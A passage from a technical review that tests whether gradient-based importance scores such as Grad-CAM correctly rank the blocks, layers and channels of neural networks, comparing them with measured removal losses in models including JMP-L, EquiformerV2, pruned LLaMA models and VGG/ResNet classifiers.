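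The depth rule was also available in advance. Ghunaim and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the deeper layers of language models often contributed little, and say their own scores fit that finding. The formula for their pruned model can only remove blocks from the end, so they would have built the same smaller models without calculating any gradients.

Removing the last two blocks cuts JMP-L from 161 million weights to 108 million and raises its speed from 19.1 structures per second to 25.6. After fine-tuning with a fixed amount of computing time, the model with five interaction blocks matched the full one across five data sets. The model with four was competitive on most of them but lagged on the large molecules of MD22. Pruned models also did better than models of the same size trained from scratch, often by a wide margin. These results support cutting blocks from the end of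 JMP-L, but they are equally consistent with the score and the depth rule.

The removal losses departed from the depth order in one place, where f4 mattered more than f3. A score could do better than depth in this test only by ranking f4 above f3, and the gradient score did not.

Other simple rankings are worth including in a test like this, though ranking by size is uninformative on this network because all six interaction blocks tie at about 26 million weights each. A ranking by the overall magnitude of each block's weights needs no data and could differ from a ranking by depth. Rankings by the activation alone and by the gradient alone could also differ from it, and they would show whether the product does better than its parts. Ghunaim and colleagues report none of these rankings.

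### Leaving out the embedding

The gradient and depth rankings disagree about one part of the model, the embedding, which depth ranks first and the gradient score ranks near the bottom. The ablation test reasonably excluded the embedding, because the network would hardly function without it. But excluding the component that the score misranks most makes the score look more accurate.

As a rough calculation, suppose the embedding has the fifth-highest Grad-CAM score, just above f6 and f7, but removing it would do more damage than removing any interaction block. Grad-CAM would then wrongly rank four blocks above it, and the swap of f3 and f4 would add a fifth wrong pair. Kendall's correlation would fall from 0.87 to 0.52 and Spearman's from 0.94 to 0.61. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven components, 343 (6.8%) would match the ablation ranking at least as well, so the agreement would no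 longer be clearly better than chance. The depth ranking would still have only one wrong pair and a Kendall correlation of 0.90.

These figures depend on an experiment that nobody has reported. Still, Ghunaim and colleagues overruled the embedding's score because they believed that removing the embedding could badly disrupt the model. This should count as an error in the ranking, even though they caught it.

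### One run per block

Each of the six removal losses comes from a single fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning starts from randomly initialized prediction layers, so the error varies slightly between runs, with standard deviation σ. If two blocks have true removal losses that differ by σ, one run of each will put them in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging three runs of each lowers this to 11%, and averaging five lowers it to 6%.

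Six blocks form five neighboring pairs. If the blocks in every pair differed by about σ, even a perfect score would appear to get roughly one pair wrong. The one swap observed, between f3 and f4, may therefore be noise. The agreements may also be noise, particularly at the bottom of the list. Removing f7 left the model about as accurate as before, and removing f6 as well did little further harm on most data sets, so the gap between those two blocks may be small compared with σ.

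Gasteiger and colleagues also couldn't repeat every run when they compared 18 design choices on several data sets. They trained the standard model five times on each data set and each variant once, and assumed that the variants would vary as much as the standard model. This assumption could be wrong for a variant that trains less stably, but the estimated variation at least shows which differences are too small to interpret. Doing the same for JMP-L would have added about five runs to the existing six, whereas repeating every removal five times would have added 24.

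Full repeats also show how well one removal ranking predicts the next. If two repeats correlated at only 0.8, we shouldn't expect any score to reach a correlation of 1 with either.

The length of each run also matters. In the main experiments, the fine-tuning budget for most tasks was one day on a single graphics processor, which isn't always enough for a model to finish learning. Gasteiger and colleagues warn against judging designs by early results. In their tests on OC20, one way of representing the distances between atoms was substantially better early in training but worse by the end. A test with a fixed budget partly measures how quickly a network recovers from losing a block, which may differ from how well it eventually recovers.

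### Scores and removals from different data

Ghunaim and colleagues calculated the scores on the pre-training data, mostly catalysts, and measured the removal losses on small molecules. In the pre-training loss, Shoghi's team had weighted the force errors in each data set by the average number of atoms in its examples, which is about 73 for OC20 and 80 for OC22, but only 15 for ANI-1x and 14 for Transition-1x. If the scores used the same weights, catalysts counted about five times as much as small molecules in the force part of the loss, even with equal numbers of examples.

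There is good evidence that results on one kind of data may not carry over to the other. Gasteiger and colleagues ranked many variants of their network by force error on each data set and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation. The ranking on MD17, the original version of rMD17, was especially different from the ranking on OC20. Many parts of the network improved accuracy on some data sets and reduced it on others.

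The rMD17 task may also not need the whole of JMP-L. When Shoghi and colleagues tested JMP-L on aspirin, one of the task's ten molecules, its average force error was 5.1 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström). MACE, a rival model with only about 3 million weights, reached 6.6. When Gasteiger's team trained their networks from scratch, the best ones for aspirin had few blocks. Pre-training seems to remove much of the disadvantage of larger networks, but a single small molecule is still an easy test of which blocks a general model needs.

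Fine-tuning changes the network as well as the data. During pre-training, JMP-L predicts forces directly. For rMD17, Shoghi and colleagues replaced the prediction layers and calculated forces from the rate at which the predicted energy changes as each atom moves. If the check followed the same procedure, the gradients in the score passed through the original prediction layers, but the removal losses were measured after those layers had been replaced.

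Another experiment by Ghunaim and colleagues suggests that this can matter. The first shared output layer takes the joined list as input, so its weights help determine every block's score. When the researchers pruned the model and gave this layer random weights before fine-tuning, accuracy hardly changed on three of the five data sets. On those tasks, fine-tuning could relearn whatever the score captured about how the output layers use each block. On rMD17 and on QM9, a set of small molecules, the random weights noticeably reduced accuracy, so the original weights were still useful there.

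Using the loss as the target, by contrast, may be less harmful than the sign problem suggests. The model's loss is based on absolute errors, whose gradient depends on an error's direction but not its size. In a well-trained model, predictions should be too high about as often as too low, so the positive and negative products should roughly balance. Absolute error also avoids the problem Mozer and Smolensky had with squared error.

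The most direct check would remove each of the six blocks in turn and measure the loss on the pre-training data, using the original prediction layers and no further training. This would take only six sets of forward passes over a few thousand examples. If the score failed that test, its success on rMD17 would look like a coincidence or an effect of depth. If it passed, we would still need to test whether the order holds after fine-tuning.

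### Is the score more reliable near the output?

Ghunaim and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM gives more reliable estimates for the deeper blocks, which are closer to the prediction layers. Their evidence is that Grad-CAM swapped f3 and f4 but ranked f5, f6 and f7 correctly. With one run per block, a single swap is not enough to establish this pattern, especially since Grad-CAM also ranked f2 correctly, and f2 is the interaction block farthest from the output.

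The score captures only direct effects, so it includes all of f7's influence but leaves out f2's effects through the five later blocks. If these omitted effects tend to grow with the number of later blocks, the score should be less accurate for blocks nearer the input. This explanation is an inference from the network's design, and neither the score nor the removal test measured indirect effects separately.

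The explanation fits the embedding's low score but not the swap between f3 and f4. Block f3 has four later blocks to act through and f4 has three, so the score should miss more of f3's effect and rank it too low relative to f4. Instead, f3 ranked above f4 by score and below it by removal. Indirect effects could explain this only if f4 influences the later blocks more strongly than f3 does. Noise or the change of data explains the swap at least as well.

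If recalculating the scores with the total gradient moved the embedding to the top of the ranking, the missing indirect effects would be the likely cause of its low score. If f3 and f4 also changed places, the same explanation would become more plausible for their original order.

### Damage before and after retraining

Ghunaim and colleagues removed blocks cumulatively from the end and measured the force error before any retraining. They didn't remove each block separately on the pre-training data. They then briefly distilled each smaller model, training it to reproduce the full model's predictions and some of its internal features. This used less than 1.5% of the pre-training data and took under two days on one graphics processor. Each cell in the table gives the error straight after removal, then the error after distillation, both in meV/Å.

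| Blocks removed | OC20 | OC22 | ANI-1x | Transition-1x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| f7 | 39.1 / 19.8 | 45.7 / 25.8 | 220.0 / 30.1 | 48.5 / 16.0 |
| f6 and f7 | 65.3 / 26.7 | 68.9 / 34.5 | 443.4 / 58.1 | 99.8 / 24.2 |
| f5 to f7 | 94.1 / 42.1 | 99.3 / 45.6 | 615.1 / 97.6 | 149.6 / 39.1 |
| f4 to f7 | 106.6 / 52.1 | 111.9 / 56.3 | 711.8 / 144.4 | 188.3 / 53.3 |

Block f7 had one of the lowest importance scores, but removing it alone made the error on ANI-1x almost ten times as large and roughly doubled the error on the two catalyst data sets. Distillation then undid 96% of the increase on ANI-1x and 87% on OC20. After fine-tuning on other tasks, the five-block model was as good as the full one even without distillation.

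So f7 is either nearly irrelevant or badly needed, depending on whether the model is trained further, but its score is the same in both cases. A low share of the total relevance can't show that a block is safe to delete from the model as it stands, because dividing by the total removes all information about the size of the effects. At most, the score can show that deleting f7 would do less harm than deleting another block. The cumulative results don't test even that, because every model in the table still contains the earlier blocks f2 and f3.

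The differences between the rows are a weak basis for ranking the blocks. On ANI-1x, removing f7 adds 197.5 to the pre-distillation error, and then removing f6, f5 and f4 in turn adds another 223.4, 171.7 and 96.7. If earlier blocks mattered more, the additions should keep growing, but f4 adds the least on every data set except Transition-1x. The small increase for f4 isn't good evidence against the score either, because the network has already lost three blocks and predicts forces very badly before f4 is removed.

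After distillation, the additions grow from f7 to f6 to f5 on all four data sets. This pattern is consistent with the scores, but it could also appear if the blocks were interchangeable, because each removal leaves fewer blocks to compensate for the loss. To separate a block's importance from when it was removed, the researchers would have to remove the blocks in several orders.

### The same score on a second network

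Ghunaim and colleagues repeated part of the study on EquiformerV2, a transformer for molecules with eight blocks and 31 million weights. They took a version others had trained on OC20 and trained it further on 8 million examples, 2 million from each of the four data sets. The scores, calculated on 1,000 examples from each data set, again declined toward the end of the network.

This time, removing the last block had little effect. Before distillation, the force error rose from 26.1 to 27.9 meV/Å on OC20 and from 17.6 to 19.9 on Transition-1x, but fell from 43.1 to 42.0 on ANI-1x. Distillation then raised the ANI-1x error to 53.4. Removing more blocks did serious damage. With four blocks removed, the ANI-1x error was 185.5 before distillation and 68.8 after.

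Grad-CAM scores decline with depth in both networks, but removing the last block increased the error on ANI-1x tenfold in one and did not increase it in the other. A researcher could not have predicted this difference from the decline alone.

The results after fine-tuning were mixed too. With one block removed, EquiformerV2 performed about as well as the full model, or better, on QM9 and on SPICE, a set of larger molecules. On rMD17 and on QMOF, a set of porous materials, accuracy fell as blocks were removed, even with distillation. Ghunaim and colleagues offer two explanations: a network of 31 million weights may have no spare capacity, and 8 million examples may have been too few for it to learn fully general features. Either would limit how much anyone could prune, whatever ranking they used.

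They also say that the growing error confirms that the deeper blocks contribute less. It can't confirm this, because they removed blocks only from the end, and a network usually gets worse as it loses more blocks. A one-at-a-time test on EquiformerV2 would provide 28 pairs to compare instead of 15, but if the scores fall steadily from the first block to the last, it still couldn't separate the score from depth. That would take a network whose gradient ranking differs from its depth order.

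## What checks on whole layers and blocks have found

The gradient ranking of JMP-L's blocks matched their depth order, so we can't tell from that model whether gradients add anything to ranking by depth. Researchers have compared gradient rankings on other networks with rankings by depth, weight size and measured removal loss, and the results vary widely. Pruning by gradients worked better than pruning by measured removal loss in one language model, but it left another barely better than guessing.

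### Object detectors

Shukla and Tapas (2026), in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, ranked the convolutional layers of object detection networks. To score a layer, they multiplied each activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, summed the absolute values, and averaged the sum over a small set of images. They set all the weights in the lowest-scoring 5% of layers to zero and tested the network without retraining. For comparison, they did the same to the layers with the smallest total weight magnitude.

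According to the paper's abstract, the gradient ranking led to "improved accuracy-efficiency trade-offs". The table below gives the results for five detectors. Accuracy is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects and places boxes around them precisely.

| Detector | Accuracy before pruning | After pruning by gradient | After pruning by weight size | Speed change, gradient | Speed change, weight size |
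|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.157 | +107% | +115% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.150 | +54% | +52% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.153 | +10% | −14% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.152 | 0.148 | 0.155 | −1% | +2% |
| RetinaNet | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.149 | −1% | +6% |

In four of the five detectors, accuracy fell more with the gradient ranking than with the weight-size ranking. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.8% with gradients and 0.2% with weight size. The abstract reports RetinaNet's accuracy, the one case where gradients did better, and ShuffleNetV2's speed, but not ShuffleNetV2's 2% loss of accuracy.

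This isn't good evidence that weight size is the better guide either. If the two rankings were equally good, weight size would still have a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five comparisons. The test also covers only the bottom two or three layers of each list, which is 5% of ResNet-50's roughly 50 convolutional layers. But the gradient ranking did not come out ahead despite having an advantage, since Shukla and Tapas calculated its scores on images from the same set they used to measure accuracy.

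The two rankings often disagreed about which layers mattered least. Shukla and Tapas take this as a sign that weight size is a poor guide to what a layer contributes. They note that early layers have few weights but often get high gradient scores, which they attribute to those layers' influence on the loss. Size bias could produce the same pattern even if every layer mattered equally, because early layers usually have more activations and later ones more weights. Removing the layers one at a time would show which explanation is right.

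The speed figures are of little use in judging either ranking. A layer full of zeros is still in the network, and a graphics processor normally takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Shukla and Tapas acknowledge that the number of weights and the theoretical number of calculations stay the same, and suggest that some hardware may run faster with many zeros. That effect can't easily explain why MobileNetV2 doubled its speed after 5% of its layers were set to zero, or why ShuffleNetV2 slowed down by 14%. Variation in the timing is a more likely cause. To make the network reliably faster, they would have to delete the layers from the program.

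### Language models and the blocks that need protection

Most tests at this scale come from depth pruning, which removes whole blocks from language models so that they generate text faster. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Shortened LLaMA*, compared several ways of choosing the blocks. Their gradient score uses weights where Grad-CAM uses activations:

$$I_n=\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{block }n}\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

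Each term estimates how much the loss would change if one weight became zero. Setting all the weights in a block to zero has the same effect as skipping the block. The effects of different weights may cancel when the whole block is removed, but the absolute values prevent them from cancelling in the estimate.

The direct alternative was to remove each block in turn and measure the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text). The table shows results for LLaMA-7B after removing about 20% of its weights and briefly retraining it. Accuracy is averaged over seven multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 36%.

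| Ranking | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 12.6 | 66.3 |
| Weight size | 7,721 | 34.4 |
| Weight size, six blocks protected | 19.4 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 3,632 | 35.5 |
| Gradient, six blocks protected | 20.2 | 63.5 |
| Measured removal | 17.7 | 61.9 |

The early blocks had low gradient scores, but removing them damaged the model so badly that retraining couldn't repair it. Kim and colleagues therefore added a rule to keep the first four blocks and the last two. They didn't need this rule when they ranked blocks by the measured effect of removing them, because removing the first or last blocks raised perplexity sharply.

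With the six blocks protected, the gradient ranking produced higher accuracy than measured removal, though worse perplexity. It also beat the weight-size ranking by 7.4 points, so the gradients contained useful information about the middle of the network. When the researchers removed 35% of the weights, the accuracy gap between gradients and measured removal shrank to 0.2 points (55.4% for gradients and 55.2% for measured removal).

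A plausible reason for the low scores here is that removing a block can be a much larger change than the small one a gradient describes. In Pythia, for example, Hinostroza and colleagues found that the first block changes the representation's direction far more than any other block does. Missing indirect effects may explain why JMP-L's embedding scored too low, but they can't explain these scores, because the gradient with respect to a block's weights already includes every route through later blocks. *Prune&Comp* (2025) still describes the gradient method with the same six blocks manually protected.

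### Gradients against depth, similarity and measured removal

In *SHIFT-LLM*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the similarity ranking with a depth rule, which was impossible on JMP-L. They removed 25% of the blocks from four language models and tested them without retraining. The depth rule removes blocks from the end but keeps the last one. The similarity ranking removes the blocks that change the direction of the representation least. Each figure is the average accuracy on seven tests, in percent, and guessing again scores about 36%.

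| Ranking | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 59.9 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Gradient | 45.9 | 51.2 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Depth | 43.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 53.5 |
| Weight size | 47.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |
| Similarity | 45.8 | 52.1 | 57.2 | 55.1 |
| Measured removal (perplexity) | 45.7 | 35.9 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

The gradient ranking beat the depth rule by two or three points on three models. On Llama, the two were within 0.03 points of each other, probably because they removed nearly the same blocks. Gradients therefore seem to improve slightly on depth alone, but not in every model.

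Ranking blocks by the measured effect of removing them worked far better than ranking them by gradients on Llama, but far worse on Qwen1.5-7B, where the pruned model did no better than guessing. A ranking by measured loss can fail like this if the blocks interact, or if perplexity on ordinary web text poorly predicts test performance. Anyone who judged the gradient ranking against it on Qwen would have marked down the ranking that produced the better model.

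Bahri and colleagues also replaced each removed block with a simple linear formula fitted to reproduce what the block had added. On Llama, this raised the accuracy of the gradient-pruned model from 43.3% to 59.0%. The model pruned by measured removal improved only from 61.2% to 62.2%, so the gap between the two shrank from 18 points to 3. Gradient-based pruning had mostly removed blocks that the network needed but that a much simpler calculation could replace.

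Hinostroza and colleagues measured the loss from removal by accuracy on the task itself. They removed 25% of LLaMA3-8B without retraining, recalculating the scores after each step. When they used each task's own training examples to choose the blocks, average accuracy over eight tasks was 67.5% for measured removal, 59.5% for similarity and 52.4% for gradients. The unpruned model averaged 70.0%. On Mistral-7B, average accuracy was 67.0% for measured removal, 58.0% for similarity and 38.4% for gradients, while guessing would give about 34%.

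Measured removal gives the exact loss only for the data used to choose the blocks, and it lost this advantage when that data came from a different task. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA3-8B using general web text to choose the blocks, and accuracy fell to 50.2% for measured removal, below 56.2% for gradients and 59.7% for similarity.

Similarity did well in these tests, even though it poorly predicts the effect of removing a single block. Hinostroza and colleagues compared it with the fall in accuracy from removing each of the 28 middle blocks of three models, over ten data sets. The strength of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. *SimDiff* (2026) reports that pruning by similarity alone can make some models collapse, so the good results on Llama may not carry over to other designs.

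The best result for gradients is in *From LLMs to LRMs* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They pruned an instruction-tuned Llama model and then retrained it, using its original instruction data both to score the blocks and to retrain. With 20% removed, the model pruned by gradient ranking scored 69.0% on classification tests, compared with 64.5% to 66.7% for three rankings based on similarity or measured removal. On tests of writing text or code, the model scored 62.4% before pruning, 56.1% after pruning by gradients, and 37.8% to 49.4% after pruning by the other rankings. Gradients still led with 40% removed but had no consistent lead at 60%.

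The advantage also disappeared in a second Llama model, which Ding and colleagues had trained to write out long chains of reasoning. With 20% removed, its average score fell from 35.7% to about 20% under all four rankings. They attribute the gradient method's success on the first model to a second-order approximation, which would include curvature, but they define the importance score as a first-order product of gradient and weight, so curvature can't be the reason. The use of the model's own training data is a more plausible explanation, though the other rankings had the same data.

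### Robot controllers

Pruning results show whether a ranking produces a good smaller model, but not whether each layer's score is right. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, checked individual layers by comparing gradient estimates with activation patching. They studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In both models, one part interprets the images and instruction, and a second transformer, the action expert, produces the movements. The action expert starts from random numbers and repeatedly predicts how to change them to get the right movement. The target was the squared error of that prediction.

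Wulff and Cangelosi ran each model with the original instruction and with a corrupted one. Some corruptions replaced a word with a synonym or a more general term, and others reversed a direction, named an object that wasn't in the scene or deleted the instruction. They then ran the corrupted instruction again, but replaced the attention output at one layer of the action expert with the output from the original run. The exact effect was the resulting change in the error. The gradient estimate was the difference between the two attention outputs multiplied by the gradient from the corrupted run.

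In GR00T, the estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.946, with a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the two correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero.

Some of the worst errors in π0.5 were estimates with the wrong sign. In four layers, the gradient estimate was slightly positive, while the exact effect was strongly negative. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that these corruptions may push a layer past a threshold or into saturation. Leaving out the four layers raised the rank correlation to 0.251, but the ordinary correlation only to 0.097, so they were not the only problem. The estimates also tended to be too small, particularly in some early layers. The proposed reason is that a change in an early layer passes through more nonlinear steps before it reaches the output.

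Distance from the output can't by itself explain the difference between the models, because GR00T's action expert has 32 layers and its estimates were still accurate. GR00T also has separate attention layers that process the instruction and images, while π0.5's action expert shares its attention with the part of the model that processes them. This difference may affect how nonlinear each model's response is, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't establish that.

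Even GR00T's high correlation is an imperfect test of how well gradients rank layers. It combines results from different corruptions, so it may be high partly because some corruptions have larger effects at every layer. Wulff and Cangelosi also used the gradient estimates to help choose which layers to patch, so they could have missed important layers with estimates near zero, especially in π0.5, where the estimates were least reliable.

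### Exact orderings in small networks

Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023), in *SAFER*, tested layer rankings on thousands of small networks, each with two to six layers or blocks and trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They disturbed one layer at a time, for example by setting a random share of its weights or activations to zero, and ranked the layers by the effect. The table shows how often each score put all the layers in exactly this order. The scores use the weights and their gradients, and each layer's score is the largest value among its weights.

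| Network and disturbance | Weight size | Gradient | Weight × gradient | Grad-CAM++, adapted to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, some activations zeroed | 82% | 82% | 82% | 33% |
| Plain, some weights zeroed | 25% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| With residual connections, some weights zeroed | 46% | 47% | 43% | 64% |
| Transformer, some weights zeroed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |

For a plain network with two to six layers, a random order would be exactly right about 14% of the time, so the gradient scores did far better than chance. But weight size did equally well in the first row, so that result is no reason to calculate gradients. The plain gradient and weight × gradient did far better than weight size only when the weights of plain networks were disturbed. Grad-CAM++, which also uses gradients, did much better than weight size on the transformers and the networks with residual connections, but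 far worse when activations were zeroed in plain networks.

The zeros for transformers may be less serious than they look, because an order with just one neighboring pair swapped counts as a complete failure. Transformers may also have many more layers to put in order, since each block contains several. Yvinec and colleagues still conclude that none of their scores works satisfactorily on transformers.

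They also compared five ways of combining the values within a layer. Taking the largest value gave the right order 39.8% of the time on average. Adding up the absolute values did worst, at 36.1%, which they attribute to the sum's bias toward wide layers. The difference is small, but layer size varies much less in these networks than in VGG-16.

### What separates agreement from failure

Gradient rankings seem to work better when the change to each layer is small, as when its weights are rounded, than when a whole block is removed, which sets all its weights to zero. Yvinec and colleagues used these rankings to decide how precisely to store the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier. They gave the most important third of the layers five bits per weight, the middle third four and the least important third three. With one rounding method, ImageNet accuracy was 63.4% when every layer had four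 bits and 71.0% when weight × gradient determined the number of bits. A better rounding method already reached 74.0% with four bits in every layer, and using the ranking added only 0.3 points.

The choice of blocks to compare matters as much. The gradient ranking of LLaMA-7B failed completely when it covered every block, but was competitive with a ranking based on measured removal when it covered only the middle 26. A good result on the middle blocks doesn't show that the score is reliable for the first and last ones. Researchers who exclude those blocks should report that as part of the method, because the ranking didn't identify them as blocks to exclude.

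Some apparent failures of gradient rankings come from removing several blocks at once. Hinostroza and colleagues measured the loss on math problems from removing each block of Mistral-7B on its own. Removing the eight least important blocks together gave an accuracy of 0.22. When they instead removed one block at a time and measured the remaining blocks again after each removal, they removed a different eight and accuracy was 0.44. The first set came from exact measurements, so a gradient score that perfectly predicted the effect of removing each block alone would have chosen the same poor set.

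Retraining can hide the difference between a good ranking and a bad one. After Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25% of the blocks and retrained the model, even random choices were competitive. The choice mattered more when they removed 50%. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score, the retrained models reached 42.2 when blocks were chosen by measuring the effect of removing them, 31.2 when chosen by similarity and 20.5 when chosen at random. The choice also mattered when Ding and colleagues pruned an instruction-following model by 20%, especially on tests that require writing.

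Ranking whole blocks by gradients may not save time. Measuring the effect of removing each block in a 32-block language model takes only 32 forward passes per example. The gradient ranking uses one forward and one backward pass, which should take about a tenth as much computation, but Hinostroza and colleagues needed an average of 10.4 hours to prune a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B by gradients and 4.6 hours by measured accuracy. Ranking by similarity took nine minutes. Gradients were probably slower for a practical reason, such as the memory needed to hold a gradient for each of eight billion weights.

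## What checks on channels, heads and neurons have found

Gradients save much more computation in ranking channels or neurons than in ranking a few dozen blocks, because an image classifier can have thousands of channels and a language model hundreds of thousands of neurons. Removing one small component also changes the network less, which should make gradient estimates more accurate. In several image classifiers, the rank correlation between gradient scores and the measured effects of removal is above 0.9. But it can fall to 0.3 when researchers take the gradient one step earlier in the network, and in language models the accuracy of gradient scores varies widely between kinds of component.

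### Channels in image classifiers

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to recognize 200 bird species, removed each channel in turn and recorded the absolute change in the loss. They compared the resulting ranking with one based on gradient × activation, and repeated the test on flowers and on the older network AlexNet. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations with the removal ranking. "Normalized" means they rescaled the scores within each layer.

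| Network and data | Gradient × activation, within layers | Gradient × activation, all layers | Gradient × activation, all layers, normalized | Weight size, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

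The raw scores ranked channels fairly well within a layer but were almost useless for comparing channels in different layers of VGG-16. This is probably because the score averages the products over a channel's grid, whereas the predicted effect of removing the channel is their sum. A channel has 50,176 positions in VGG-16's first layer and 196 in its last, so averaging shrinks the first layer's scores 256 times as much. In the removal tests, channels in earlier layers tended to matter more, so this bias made the ranking worse. Normalizing the scores within each layer cancels the effect of grid size.

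Erasing the real differences between layers as well did little harm in VGG-16, where every layer had channels near both the top and the bottom of the removal ranking.

The scores were most accurate in the first and last layers of VGG-16. On the bird task, the correlation was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the thirteenth. The highest correlation was in the layer farthest from the output, whereas Ghunaim and colleagues suggested that gradient scores are more reliable near the output.

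Accuracy on ImageNet was lower, and weight size predicted the removal ranking better than the normalized gradient score. AlexNet had learned ImageNet from scratch, whereas the other four networks had been fine-tuned on a small data set, so their good results may depend partly on fine-tuning. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned this AlexNet, retraining briefly after each removal, the gradient ranking beat random removal by 1 to 10 percentage points at the same number of channels, but by only 0 to 4 points at the same amount of computation.

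Among the lowest-scoring 10% of VGG-16's channels, the part of the ranking that matters most for pruning, the score followed the size of the activation much more closely than the size of the gradient. Ranking by average activation alone also did reasonably well on the bird task, with a correlation of 0.64 across layers after normalization.

### Residual networks and batch normalization

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) tested the 2016 score on ImageNet classifiers in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. Across all layers, its correlation with measured importance was 0.968 in VGG-11 but only 0.287 in the newer ResNet-101. They attribute the lower correlation to the assumption that every layer is equally important, which fails in networks with residual connections.

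Their new score needs no such assumption. It gives each channel its own Mozer and Smolensky dial and squares the slope of the loss with respect to that dial. The slope equals gradient × activation summed over the channel rather than averaged, so it is on the same scale in every layer. To check the score, they set each channel to zero in turn and measured the change in loss on a few thousand images.

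| Network | New score, within layers | New score, all layers | 2016 score, all layers | Weight size, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.287 | 0.587 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.472 | 0.300 |
| VGG-11 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.812 |

These are the strongest results for any gradient ranking of channels described here. The correlations across all layers are high partly because layers differ in importance, so a score that ranks the layers correctly will also rank most pairs of channels correctly. The lower correlations within layers are more relevant to someone who plans to remove a fixed share of each layer.

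The correlation across layers depended strongly on whether the dials came before or after batch normalization, which during training rescales each channel to a standard average and spread over a batch of images. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, it was 0.924 with the dials after the normalization and 0.295 with some of them before it. Turning down a dial before the normalization has almost no effect, because the normalization scales the channel back up. The slope over the whole batch is therefore close to zero, however important the channel is. Setting the channel to exactly zero does remove it, because the normalization has nothing left to scale up.

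The slopes for individual images can still be large but cancel over the batch because their signs differ. When Molchanov and colleagues squared each image's slope before averaging, the correlation for the badly placed dials rose from 0.295 to 0.900.

Adding second derivatives raised the correlation from 0.924 to 0.957 when the dials came after the normalization, but the correlation stayed below 0.3 when they came before it. Curvature at the starting point doesn't reflect a change that happens only when the channel reaches zero. The second-order score needed too much memory to compute for the ImageNet networks, so the researchers used the first-order score for the rest of their work.

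Optimal Brain Damage, an older score that uses only second derivatives, correlated with measured importance at 0.901 on ResNet-18 but pruned the network badly. Molchanov and colleagues had squared its values to compare them with the squared removal losses, but they kept the signs for pruning, as the original method requires. This moved channels with large negative values from near the top of the ranking to the very bottom.

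Even an accurate ranking goes out of date as pruning proceeds. Removing 10,000 channels from ResNet-101 in one step, then retraining, gave an error rate of 25.3%. Removing 100 at a time and recalculating the scores gave 24.6%. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recommends recalculating for attention heads too, since removing any head changes the gradients and activations of the others.

### Grad-CAM's own channel weights

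Grad-CAM gives every channel a weight for each image, and it is natural to ask whether these weights match the effects of removing the channels. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, replaced the weights with measured effects. They set channel k to zero, run the rest of the network again and use the fraction of the class score that disappears:

$$w_k^c=\frac{y^c-y^c_{\text{without }k}}{y^c}$$

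Ablation takes one extra run per channel, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The comparison with Grad-CAM kept only the part of each image that a heatmap marked as most important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. A smaller fall means the heatmap covered more of the evidence the classifier used.

| Network | Share of image kept | Fall in confidence, Ablation-CAM | Fall in confidence, Grad-CAM |
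|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 30% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.0% | 31.7% |

Using measured ablation effects instead of gradients gave better maps in AlexNet and VGG-16, but made hardly any difference in ResNet-50. Desai and Ramaswamy's explanation is that AlexNet and VGG-16 have several fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer, so the class score can level off and make Grad-CAM's gradients misleading. ResNet-50's class score is a weighted sum of channel averages, so gradients exactly predict the effect of removing any channel.

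The small remaining gap on ResNet-50 could come from how Ablation-CAM builds its maps. Its weights correctly measure the loss from removing each channel, but that loss already reflects the channel's activation, and the map multiplies by the activation again. Suppose a grid has one position, where channel A has gradient 1 and activation 4, and channel B has gradient 2 and activation 1. Removing A lowers the class score by 4, and removing B lowers it by 2. Grad-CAM multiplies gradient by activation, which gives the correct ratio of 4 to 2. Ablation-CAM multiplies each measured drop by the activation, which gives a ratio of 16 to 2.

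Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, avoid this by stating what the weights should achieve. Their first requirement, called sensitivity, is that a channel's total contribution to the map should equal the drop in class score when the channel is removed:

$$y^c-y^c_{\text{without }k}=\sum_{i,j}w_k^c\,A^k_{ij}$$

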